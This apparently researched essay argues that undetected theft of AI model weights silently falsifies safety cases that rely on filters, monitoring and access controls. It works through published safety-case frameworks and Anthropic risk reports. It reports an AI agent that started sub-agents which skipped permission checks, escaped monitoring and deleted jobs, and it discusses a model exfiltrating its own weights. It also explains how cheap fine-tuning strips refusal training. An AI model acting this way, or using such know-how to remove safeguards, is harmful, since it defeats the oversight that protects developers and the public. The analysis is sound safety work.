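# Undetected theft of AI model weights and the safety cases it falsifies

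## What is a deployment-specific safety case, and why does it need the weights to stay secret?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. AI developers have started to adopt the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Many arguments for the safety of an AI model depend on safeguards that the developer operates, such as filters, monitoring, user vetting and the ability to withdraw access. These safeguards act only on the copies that the developer runs. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it elsewhere if they have enough computing power. If that happens and the developer doesn't notice, the author of a safety case that depends on these safeguards will still believe it even though it is now false.

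### Weights and hosted access

A large AI model consists of a mathematical structure, called its architecture, and the numbers that fill it in, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful outputs. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes the trained weights as massive matrices that developers mostly keep in data centres, though some copies have been stored on researchers' own laptops. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable of its time) take up terabytes.

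RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

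Most people use a model through hosted access, which means they type into an application or send requests from their own software through a programming interface (API). Each request goes to an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and produces the model's answers, and the server sends back only the answer. Because every request and answer passes through the developer's machines, the developer can screen them, keep logs, close accounts, install a corrected version or switch the model off.

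None of these safeguards are in the weights. A filter, for example, is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the model's inputs or outputs. A copied model therefore has the same abilities but none of the safeguards around it. Some developers who publish their weights also release guard models, but anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass these, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

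A stolen copy does keep one safeguard, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because that training changes the weights. But it can be removed cheaply through fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Researchers cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reversed such training with fewer than 100 examples. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models for this purpose, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so resistance to tampering can only make removal more expensive. This evidence comes mostly from models whose developers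 released the weights, since outsiders can experiment on those, but the method doesn't depend on how someone got the weights.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components. Objectives define "safe enough", arguments are claims that together imply the objectives, and evidence supports those claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including its assumptions. The developer writes the case, a third party ideally reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe unless the case shows otherwise.

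Their illustrative sketch shows that much of a safety case can be about the deployment setting. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope specifies that users reach the model through an API with a free account, and that an AI assistant watches for violations and alerts staff. The assumptions include a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan or use tools. When the buffer runs out, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

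This arrangement is workable for a hosted model because a developer who cannot make the new case can withdraw the model. A stolen copy remains usable after the buffer ends, and nobody can withdraw it.

### Four kinds of argument, and which of them survive a new operator

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of what an AI safety case might argue. Under its definition, the developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period for which the system is approved, is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe counts against the system if it would have been unlikely without AI systems that are part of the deployed system "or originate from" it. On any natural reading, a stolen copy originates from the deployed system, so the definition doesn't let a developer exclude the thief's use of the model from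 the case.

Clymer and colleagues build the case in six steps. The third is to justify the "deployment assumptions", claims about the setting that the developer must establish before turning to how the AI systems behave. Their first example is "AI system weights are secure from human actors", which becomes, in their worked outline, the claim that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from the AI systems. Whether this is true depends only on the outsiders' capabilities and the developer's security, and they suggest that independent auditors test it by attacking the developer's defences. They give the assumption one paragraph, which is very little given how much of the rest of the case depends on it, as their four kinds of argument show.

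An inability argument is a claim that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This argument still applies, at least at first, if someone else runs the model. In its standard form, a red team (people the developer asks to think like attackers) lists what someone could do with the model if it were unrestricted, "e.g. open-sourced". The team then fine-tunes the model on safe stand-ins for those tasks and checks that it still fails. In effect, the argument already covers an attacker who has the weights. But better scaffolding may later make the same weights dangerous, and Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer who plans to watch for this and withdraw the model needs the weights to be secure. Otherwise, the developer has to show a wide margin of safety from the start.

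A control argument holds that the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it. This argument fails if the weights are stolen. Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite because an irresponsible operator could run the system without the restrictions.

A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended. This argument also fails if the weights are stolen, though less obviously, because the new operator can retrain the model. An unmodified copy would presumably keep some of its good behaviour, since that behaviour is a property of the model, but a safety case cannot depend on the new operator leaving the model unmodified.

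A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers having judged the system safe. Clymer and colleagues do not list secured weights among its prerequisites, but it is still vulnerable to theft. The advisers' credibility rests on a separate trustworthiness argument, and their judgement of a monitored service does not cover an unmonitored copy. The deference argument would hold after a theft only if the advisers had also considered a stolen copy and judged it safe.

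Inability arguments withstand theft best, but Clymer and colleagues expect them to be the first to stop working. They reason that a system that could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities that an inability argument must rule out. They expect developers to rely next on control arguments, then trustworthiness, then deference. If they are right, safety cases will depend more on the secrecy of the weights just as the weights become more worth stealing.

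### Deployment-specific and weights-level claims

A deployment-specific claim is a safety claim that depends on safeguards the developer operates around the model, whereas a weights-level claim would hold for anyone running the weights in any setting.

A hypothetical company hosts a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its safety case might make the deployment-specific claim that nobody can use the model to break into a hospital's network, because a filter blocks such requests and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Or it might make the weights-level claim that the model isn't capable enough to break into a hospital's network, even with the filter off and after an expert has trained it further. If someone copies the weights, the weights-level claim remains true. The deployment-specific claim becomes false of the model, though it is still true of the company's service,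 where the filter still blocks requests and the logs look the same as before.

Not every safeguard inside the weights supports a weights-level claim. For example, "The model refuses to help with break-ins" describes the weights only until someone alters them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are in the weights, and that an adversary who obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and pass on an unconstrained version.

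Clymer and colleagues give a compact argument in which both kinds of claim appear. They offer it as the reasoning behind a 2023 commitment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to secure the weights of any model able to survive and copy itself on the internet. A system is probably safe, the argument runs, if

(it cannot replicate on its own) or (its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions on the server well enough).

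Monitoring supports the safety case only if the weights are also secure. Once the weights are stolen, even perfect monitoring adds no support, and the safety case depends entirely on the claim that the model is unable to cause harm.

The same structure shows up in the arithmetic. The total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | no theft) × P(no theft) + P(catastrophe | theft) × P(theft).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hosted model carries a 0.05% risk of catastrophe over the deployment window, against a limit of 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance of theft, and a 10% chance that a stolen copy leads to catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.25%, two and a half times the limit. Four fifths of that comes from theft, even though theft is unlikely, and better filters would reduce only the hosted model's 0.05%.

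### How secure is "secure"?

The usual standard for judging the assumption that the weights stay secret is RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, along with a rough size for the largest operation in each class, and now calls the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

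| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have far less money but real access |
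| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's definitions are more qualified than the table shows. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 class in a year, so a defence that usually holds against one attempt may not hold against repeated attempts.

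A developer at SL3 can therefore argue that criminals and its own staff will probably not get the weights, but it has no comparable argument about a foreign intelligence service. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. That personal estimate is now a year and a half old. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first revision of a standard for it, but publishing a standard is some way from having a working data centre that meets it. The levels grade only how hard the weights are to steal, and RAND left planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope.

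### Why theft is unlike a jailbreak or an outage

Developers of hosted models routinely deal with failures, and a safety case can allow for many of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training or filters should prevent. It can do real damage, but it happens on the developer's servers, so the developer may find it in the logs, patch the weakness and ban the user. Clymer and colleagues include such responses in their risk estimates. In their strictest example, the developer catches one competent attempt by an AI system to cause a catastrophe and takes every system offline until the safety case is approved again. An outage is easier to handle, because customers complain within minutes and nobody can misuse the model while engineers restore the service.

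A thief who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so no file goes missing and the service keeps running. The theft is also irreversible. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. After a public release, hosting sites can remove the download page, which stops casual users, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no way to roll back all existing copies. If a thief keeps the weights private, there is no download page to remove.

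The thief also doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give a developer reasons to be careful. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, it can retrain the model, tighten the filters or retire the service, but none of these steps changes the stolen copy.

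## Which claims in a safety case become false when the weights are stolen?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the complete argument that a hypothetical developer might give for hosting a dangerous AI assistant, in enough detail to check each claim against a theft. Some of the contributors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Joshua Clymer was also the first author of the 2024 report that set out four kinds of safety argument, and this one is what that report calls a control argument. The developer can't make an inability argument, because its tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant would give real help to people planning large-scale harm. The paper never mentions theft of the weights.

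### How the argument works

The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from some class of risks, X, above a threshold, T. The developer might measure harm in deaths per year or in money. The developer worries about a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who follows a particular route to harm, pathway Y. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

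The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, and runs classifiers that screen every request and answer. It bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it finds.

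The assistant's training is the only safeguard in the weights, and a thief can cheaply remove the refusals it produces. A developer could also try to remove dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have broken state-of-the-art unlearning by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and that a user can sometimes put removed knowledge back through the prompt.

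To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents pathway Y, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent on evasion. It adds a time penalty for each ban instead of banning red-team accounts, because real bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needs to get round the identity checks. The developer then puts the resulting curve into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds, and compares the estimate with T.

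### The claims after a theft

The table lists the claims in the same order as the original, which has no C2.2.1.1. A claim "survives" if it also holds for the stolen copy, "fails" if it is false of the copy, and "no longer applies" if it may be true but has no bearing on the copy's risk.

| Claim | Content | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in class X above T | Fails once enough novices can use the copy |
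| C1 | The assistant can raise that risk above T only through pathway Y | Survives at first; further training could make it false |
| C2 | If safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk through Y stays below T | No longer applies |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of identifying excess risk | Fails |
| C2.2 | Safeguard evaluations give a cautious upper bound on risk a month ahead | Fails |
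| C2.2.1 | The main evaluation does not overstate the safeguards | Fails, because C2.2.1.3 does |
| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what novices would ask | Survives |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Fails |
| C2.2.1.4 | Red-team members are more skilled than novices, with enough resources and motivation | No longer applies; the copy's users have nothing to evade |
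| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in tests as it does in deployment | Fails if the new operator retrains the model |
| C2.2.2 | The developer does not overstate the time that bans cost | Fails; the copy has no accounts to ban |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not understate current risk | Fails |
| C2.2.4 | The uplift model bounds the risk over the next month or more if all safeguards suddenly stop working | Survives for a limited time |
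| C2.3 | Forecast risk is below T, and corrections within a month keep it there | Fails |
| C3 | Safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment | Fails |

Whether theft makes C2 or C3 false depends on what "safeguards stay in place" means. If it means on every running copy of the assistant, which is the reading used in the table, theft makes C3 false and leaves C2 true but useless, since C2 is conditional on the safeguards. If it means only on the developer's own service, C3 stays true and C2 becomes false, because novices may get unrestricted help from the same assistant while every safeguard on the service is working. C0 loses its support either way. A developer could keep all three claims by defining "the AI assistant" as only the hosted service, but C0 would then leave out part of the danger from the model the developer built.

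The claims that remain true after a theft are mostly about the pathway or the model's abilities. For example, a novice trying to write a computer virus needs to ask much the same questions whoever runs the assistant. C1 is less secure because it rests on experts' reading of capability tests, and a thief can train the assistant on material that the developer never tested. C2.2.4 holds up surprisingly well because the developer has already calculated what would happen if every safeguard failed at once, which is roughly what a theft does. But the bound covers only about a month, and a thief can use a stolen copy for years.

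### The evidence that safeguards stay in place

Clymer and colleagues support C3 with two pieces of evidence. One is the developer's procedural commitments to test the safeguards before and during deployment, and to correct the deployment within a month if the forecast risk passes the threshold. A developer can keep all of these commitments even if somebody copies the weights, so they are not evidence against theft.

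The other is a single sentence, that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Running a copy of the model without the safeguards is one way to remove them. The premise that nobody will steal the weights therefore rests entirely on this sentence, which is not supported by any further evidence.

The "no actor" claim would be true if outsiders lacked either the motive or the ability to steal the weights. It is hard to believe that no outsider has a motive to steal a model that is expensive to train and useful for causing harm, so the claim depends on ability, which a developer can judge only from its own security. Even a developer at RAND's third security level can't argue that foreign intelligence services lack the ability, so it could not honestly write "no actor".

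The gap exists because Clymer and colleagues build on a five-step process from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. That process covers safeguards that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, safeguards that keep people off the system, and measures that maintain both over time. The institute expressly leaves out security against theft of the model. That exclusion is sensible for people who test filters, but somebody has to add the security argument before a board or regulator can rely on C0. Other safety cases do include a premise about security. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), for example, lists protection from tampering and theft as an assumption.

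### What a theft does to the uplift model

The uplift model gives the yearly harm to expect with the assistant deployed, minus the harm to expect without it. In each situation the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how much time novices are willing to invest. Threat experts estimate most of these quantities, with help from capability tests.

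The safeguards enter only through p. If "pre" marks the assistant without safeguards and "post" marks the assistant with them, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests the novice has had answered, and Q is the number per day the novice would get through without safeguards, so r/Q is the time the work itself takes. E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards, which the developer takes from the red team's results. In the model, a novice with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but needs E(r) longer to get them when there are safeguards. Safeguards therefore act only as a delay, which reduces harm because some people give up before they have enough answers.

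Someone with a stolen copy doesn't need to find jailbreaks or open new accounts. They have only a one-off set-up cost, S, for getting hold of the copy, finding machines to run it on and stripping out the refusals. For them the equation becomes

p_copy(r/Q + S) = p_pre(r/Q).

E(r) tends to grow with every request, because classifiers screen each one and the developer keeps patching the jailbreaks that work. S does not grow with the number of requests, and it is close to zero for customers of a reseller who has already set up the copy.

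Suppose, using invented numbers, that pathway Y takes 200 answered requests and that a novice gets through 10 a day, which makes 20 days of work. The safeguards add 180 days, so an attempt through the hosted service takes 200 days. If the delay is spread evenly over the requests, a novice who is willing to spend 60 days gives up with 60 of the 200 answers. With the stolen copy, the same novice needs 20 days plus the set-up time, and so finishes if the set-up takes no more than 40 days.

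In a hypothetical group of 100 such people, 70 would give up after 15 days, 25 after 60 days and 5 after 250 days. Only the last 5 would get all 200 answers through the hosted service. With the copy, 30 would get them, six times as many, even though no one is more skilled or determined than before.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so figures like these only illustrate the mechanism. Some of their simplifications could also make the estimate too low after a theft. They assume that a novice gains nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But the hosted service also reports people to the police, so some people who would never have asked it for help might be willing to ask a private copy. The number of attempts, a, would then rise too.

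### The month for corrections

New jailbreaks will appear after the assistant's release, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep attacking the safeguards throughout the deployment. The team may search social media and buy jailbreaks on the dark web, just as a novice could. If the risk is forecast to rise above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

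Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a set date somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. A novice who is partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster rate. Averaged over many runs, the risk rises after the jailbreak and then levels off. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross T, because an attempt takes time even with full help. A developer who reacts within one month therefore has two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attempt took only a few days.

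The one-month promise and the three-month margin both depend on the developer noticing the problem and then being able to restrict access. The developer can realistically do both with a jailbreak, because people have to use it on the developer's own servers, and the red team or a bounty hunter may find it independently.

After a theft, the three months start when novices get access to the copy, and the developer doesn't learn that date. The one-month deadline in C2.1 runs from when the developer identifies the risk. If nobody notices the theft, that month never starts, and the developer can truthfully report that it has never missed a deadline.

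Noticing the theft would not be enough to make the promise true again. Even if the developer shut down its service on the first day, the simulated risk would still rise to its higher level and stay there, whereas after a jailbreak the developer could have brought it down. The remaining options are to reduce the damage from an attempt or its chance of success by other means, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI risks.

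### Silent invalidation

Silent invalidation occurs when a premise of a safety case becomes false and nothing the developer observes shows it. In terms of probability, it occurs when every observation O that the developer makes is as likely with the premise false as with the premise true:

P(O | premise false) = P(O | premise true).

Observations of this kind aren't evidence for or against the premise, however many the developer collects. The definition of silent invalidation covers only what the developer actually observes, so if a theft leaves a trace in a network log, the invalidation is still silent unless an engineer reads the trace.

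A theft changes none of the three things that the developer in the example monitors. User traffic stays the same because the copy runs on other people's machines. Red-team results stay the same because the red team attacks the hosted service, whose safeguards still work. The risk estimate stays the same because the developer calculates it from those results and from expert judgements that nobody has a reason to revise. If some would-be attackers left the hosted service for the copy, the classifiers would flag slightly fewer requests, and the developer would probably see this as an improvement.

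The AI Security Institute's summary of its safety case, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, emphasises that the developer has a continuous signal of risk during deployment. This signal is useful against jailbreaks, but it measures only the hosted service. A developer who repeated the whole evaluation every week would therefore approve the assistant again every week after the theft. How likely a theft is to go unnoticed depends on the developer's means of detecting one, which are not part of this safety case.

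### A thief who has no reason to help novices

Intelligence services are the groups most capable of stealing weights. They have their own experts and no obvious reason to give a dangerous model to novices with less than $30,000, the only people the safety case is about. If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, C3 is false, but novices gain nothing, so C0 may well still be true.

This objection is correct as far as it goes. C0 is a claim about expected harm, though, so even a moderate chance that the copy reaches novices counts against it. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the hosted assistant's uplift is 40% of the threshold, and that novices have no chance of success without all 200 answers. If every novice could use the copy, six times as many would finish and the uplift would be 240% of the threshold. If q is the chance that this happens, the expected uplift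 as a percentage of T is

40 + 200q,

which passes 100 when q is more than 0.3. The same sum applies if the copy is certain to get out but reaches only a fraction q of the novices. So after a theft by a state that has a 5% chance of losing or sharing the copy, C0 would stand. After a theft by a gang that intends to sell access, it would probably fall.

RAND considered attackers that include criminals who want money, and these criminals would find customers for a stolen model. Google's threat researchers have found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. Much of this trade is in stolen logins, so the buyers' requests still pass through the developers' safeguards, and some sellers promise a free replacement when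 a developer bans an account. A seller with a stolen copy wouldn't need to offer that guarantee, because the developer couldn't ban the buyers. The researchers also describe criminal and state-backed groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there. A thief could use the same method to host a model far too large for a novice's computer.

A leak could spread the copy further. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The platform took down one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

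This evidence shows that buyers want cheap, unrestricted access, and that people will strip the safeguards from models and share them once they have the weights. It doesn't show that anyone has sold the stolen weights of a leading model. It is enough to reject the claim that theft is irrelevant to a safety case about novices, but this reply is weakest for intelligence services, the thieves most likely to succeed against a well-defended developer. The better reply for theft by a state is that the safety case never addressed what the state's own experts could do with the model. C1 rules out other dangers based only on tests of the developer's version, and a state can train its copy further.

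Resale also makes a theft easier to detect. The red team already searches black markets for jailbreaks, so it has a fair chance of finding an openly advertised copy. A seller who runs the copy under another name for a few customers is harder to find. In the invented example, C0 becomes false once those customers include more than 30 of every 100 would-be attackers, but the developer's risk estimate would still be 40% of the threshold.

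## What do AI developers' own risk reports say about stolen weights?

Anthropic has published far more about the security of its weights than the single sentence in the example safety case. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies on those safeguards to argue that the company's models pose little catastrophic risk. A second risk report, 186 pages long, followed in August 2026. A security blogger examined it closely in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), as did thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

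AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the stronger protections it gives to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include security for the weights and filters on what users can get from the model.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | August 2026, according to rud.is and thezvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is weight security a premise? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
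| Which attackers are excluded? | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with similar means, and insiders who can get access to the weights | The same | States using novel attacks, and sophisticated insiders |
| Is an unnoticed theft considered? | Only as something that future limits on outgoing data should make very difficult | Only if the copy becomes widely available | Anthropic lists detection controls but redacts some caveats |
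| Is anything claimed about risk once the weights are gone? | Tests should show that the excluded outside groups would gain little | Yes, for weaker models and for novel weapons | Yes, for a model that copies itself out |

### Which thieves the security is meant to stop

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic.

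Anthropic defines the "sophisticated insiders" excluded from ASL-3's scope as insiders who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes insiders with no particular skill. On RAND's scale, ASL-3 is therefore roughly SL3 without protection against the insiders who have the shortest route to the weights.

"Most attackers" is also a count of groups, whereas a safety case needs the probability of a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups want the weights and the security always stops 990 of them. If each of the other ten independently has a 2% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

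1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Anthropic could truthfully say that it stops 99% of attackers, and the weights would still have nearly a one in five chance of being stolen that year.

Anthropic's reason for leaving out the most capable attackers has changed. In May 2025 it excluded states and similar groups because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". That is a claim about the weights themselves, and if it is true, a theft by one of those groups matters less. In February 2026, Anthropic said that stopping such attackers would take more security investment than it had achieved. That explanation gives no reason to think a theft would be harmless. By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

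The original reason also never covered insiders. An employee who steals the weights may have no expertise in weapons, and may sell the copy to others without that expertise, who are the people the filters are meant to stop.

### What the February risk ratings depend on

The February report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and a theft would affect the arguments about them differently. Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet help well-resourced groups develop novel chemical and biological weapons, or help novices enough for them to do so. It also judged the model far from able to do all the work of research. Both judgements are about the model's abilities, so they would still hold at first after a theft. The argument about sabotage concerns models working inside powerful organisations, so a thief's private copy would hardly affect it.

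Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but this rating depends heavily on filters, user vetting and rapid repair of jailbreaks, none of which a stolen copy has. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that thieves could run the model on their own machines and get the long, uninterrupted help that its safeguards exist to prevent. It added that its safeguard tests might be impossible to pass if the weights were released.

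The February report lists eight ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon, and two of them involve theft. In one, the person who wants the weapon steals the weights. In its published answer, Anthropic says that most attackers would find this very challenging. It does not estimate the chance that such a theft would go unnoticed, or give any argument about how much harm the stolen copy could do.

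In the other case, a thief makes an unrestricted version widely available and somebody else uses it. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do so "without our becoming aware and taking action to shut it down". A widely available copy would be hard to hide, but Anthropic might learn of the theft only because the thief had advertised it, and by then it would be too late to recall every copy.

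Anthropic also pays specialist firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and leaked access keys. The published list doesn't include stolen weights, but Anthropic redacted part of that passage.

Anthropic's claim about its weaker models would hold even if they were stolen. It says that models below ASL-3 add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to people who want to cause harm. It moves a model up to ASL-3 when access could credibly increase the risk by an appreciable amount, so by its own classification, the models that need ASL-3 are the ones whose theft would matter. For those models, the published assessment makes no claim about known weapons that would still hold after a theft.

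The August report has something closer to one, for a model that copies its own weights out of Anthropic's systems. As thezvi describes the argument, Anthropic would probably catch the escape and then limit the harm. thezvi rejects the claim about limiting harm and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Anthropic's strongest internal model would be anything but "quite bad". Even if Anthropic is right, the argument depends on catching the escape, so it doesn't extend to an undetected theft.

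### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is available only by invitation through Project Glasswing, which helps organisations secure critical software. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 has broader filters. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic called Fable 5 the "same underlying model", with safeguards that send requests on a few sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

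Anthropic therefore needs two safety arguments for one set of weights. The argument for Mythos 5 relies on limiting who can use it, and the argument for Fable 5 relies on what the filters block. A single theft would defeat both, because the thief would have Mythos 5 without having been invited to use it, even if the weights were copied from a server that only ever ran Fable 5.

The public service can also make the restricted one less secure. Suppose a thief has a 0.2% chance of copying the weights from the machines that run Mythos 5 and, independently, a 1% chance of copying them from the machines that run Fable 5. The chance of losing Mythos 5 is then

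1 − (0.998 × 0.99) ≈ 1.2%,

six times what an assessment of its own machines would suggest. These figures are invented, but the direction is general: a restricted model is no more secret than the most exposed copy of its weights.

CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's warning that, without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". A stolen copy would lack those safeguards. The 2025 reason for excluding states is also weaker because Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, according to the evaluations that rud.is describes, and intelligence services have an obvious use for that ability. Yet thezvi notes that the weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3".

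Anthropic can't claim a large safety benefit from keeping Mythos 5 behind an invitation list and also treat the theft of its weights as minor. A theft would add little risk if similar models were already free, and rud.is suggests that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. But if that's right, the invitation list removes little risk too.

Anthropic intends to use one model, which the August report calls Model 2, only internally. thezvi reports that it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If Model 2 were stolen, outsiders would have it for the first time, without the filters used in a public release, and Anthropic would have no experience of how outsiders misuse it.

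Better safeguards may make theft more likely, so a developer that improves its filters should not assume that the probability of theft stays the same. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes to unrestricted use, for example by checking customers more strictly.

### A premise that was false for eleven months

The August report discloses a case in which a safety case was invalidated without anyone noticing, although it didn't involve theft. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters against biological weapons blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. According to rud.is, that traffic covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so there were no alarms to review.

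Anthropic published its February rating in the middle of this period. It said then that it expected filter outages to be rare, and described regular tests to check that the filters worked the same way on its own service and on two cloud platforms. thezvi notes that Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the gap was the most serious matter in the report, though most coverage led with another risk.

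Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept transcripts. It ran a new classifier over them and found no worrying misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that weren't part of safety testing. A developer would have no transcripts from a stolen copy, so nobody could later establish what it had been used for.

In another incident in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and automated monitoring covered none of them. One deleted a large number of jobs, which according to rud.is is how people discovered the problem. Nobody has reported that these agents could reach the weights, but it is worrying that they were discovered through the damage they did, because someone can copy weights without damaging anything.

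### Do the staff of partner data centres count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic argued in a public exchange that Anthropic was probably not meeting the ASL-3 standard, because people at these companies with physical access and the support of senior executives could extract the weights. The standard covers corporate espionage, and all three companies develop their own AI models.

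Anthropic's side replied that this threat was out of scope, citing the May 2025 update that excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic answered that "insiders" plainly means Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Otherwise, the critic argued, the exclusion would cover hundreds of people outside the company, some with interests opposed to Anthropic's.

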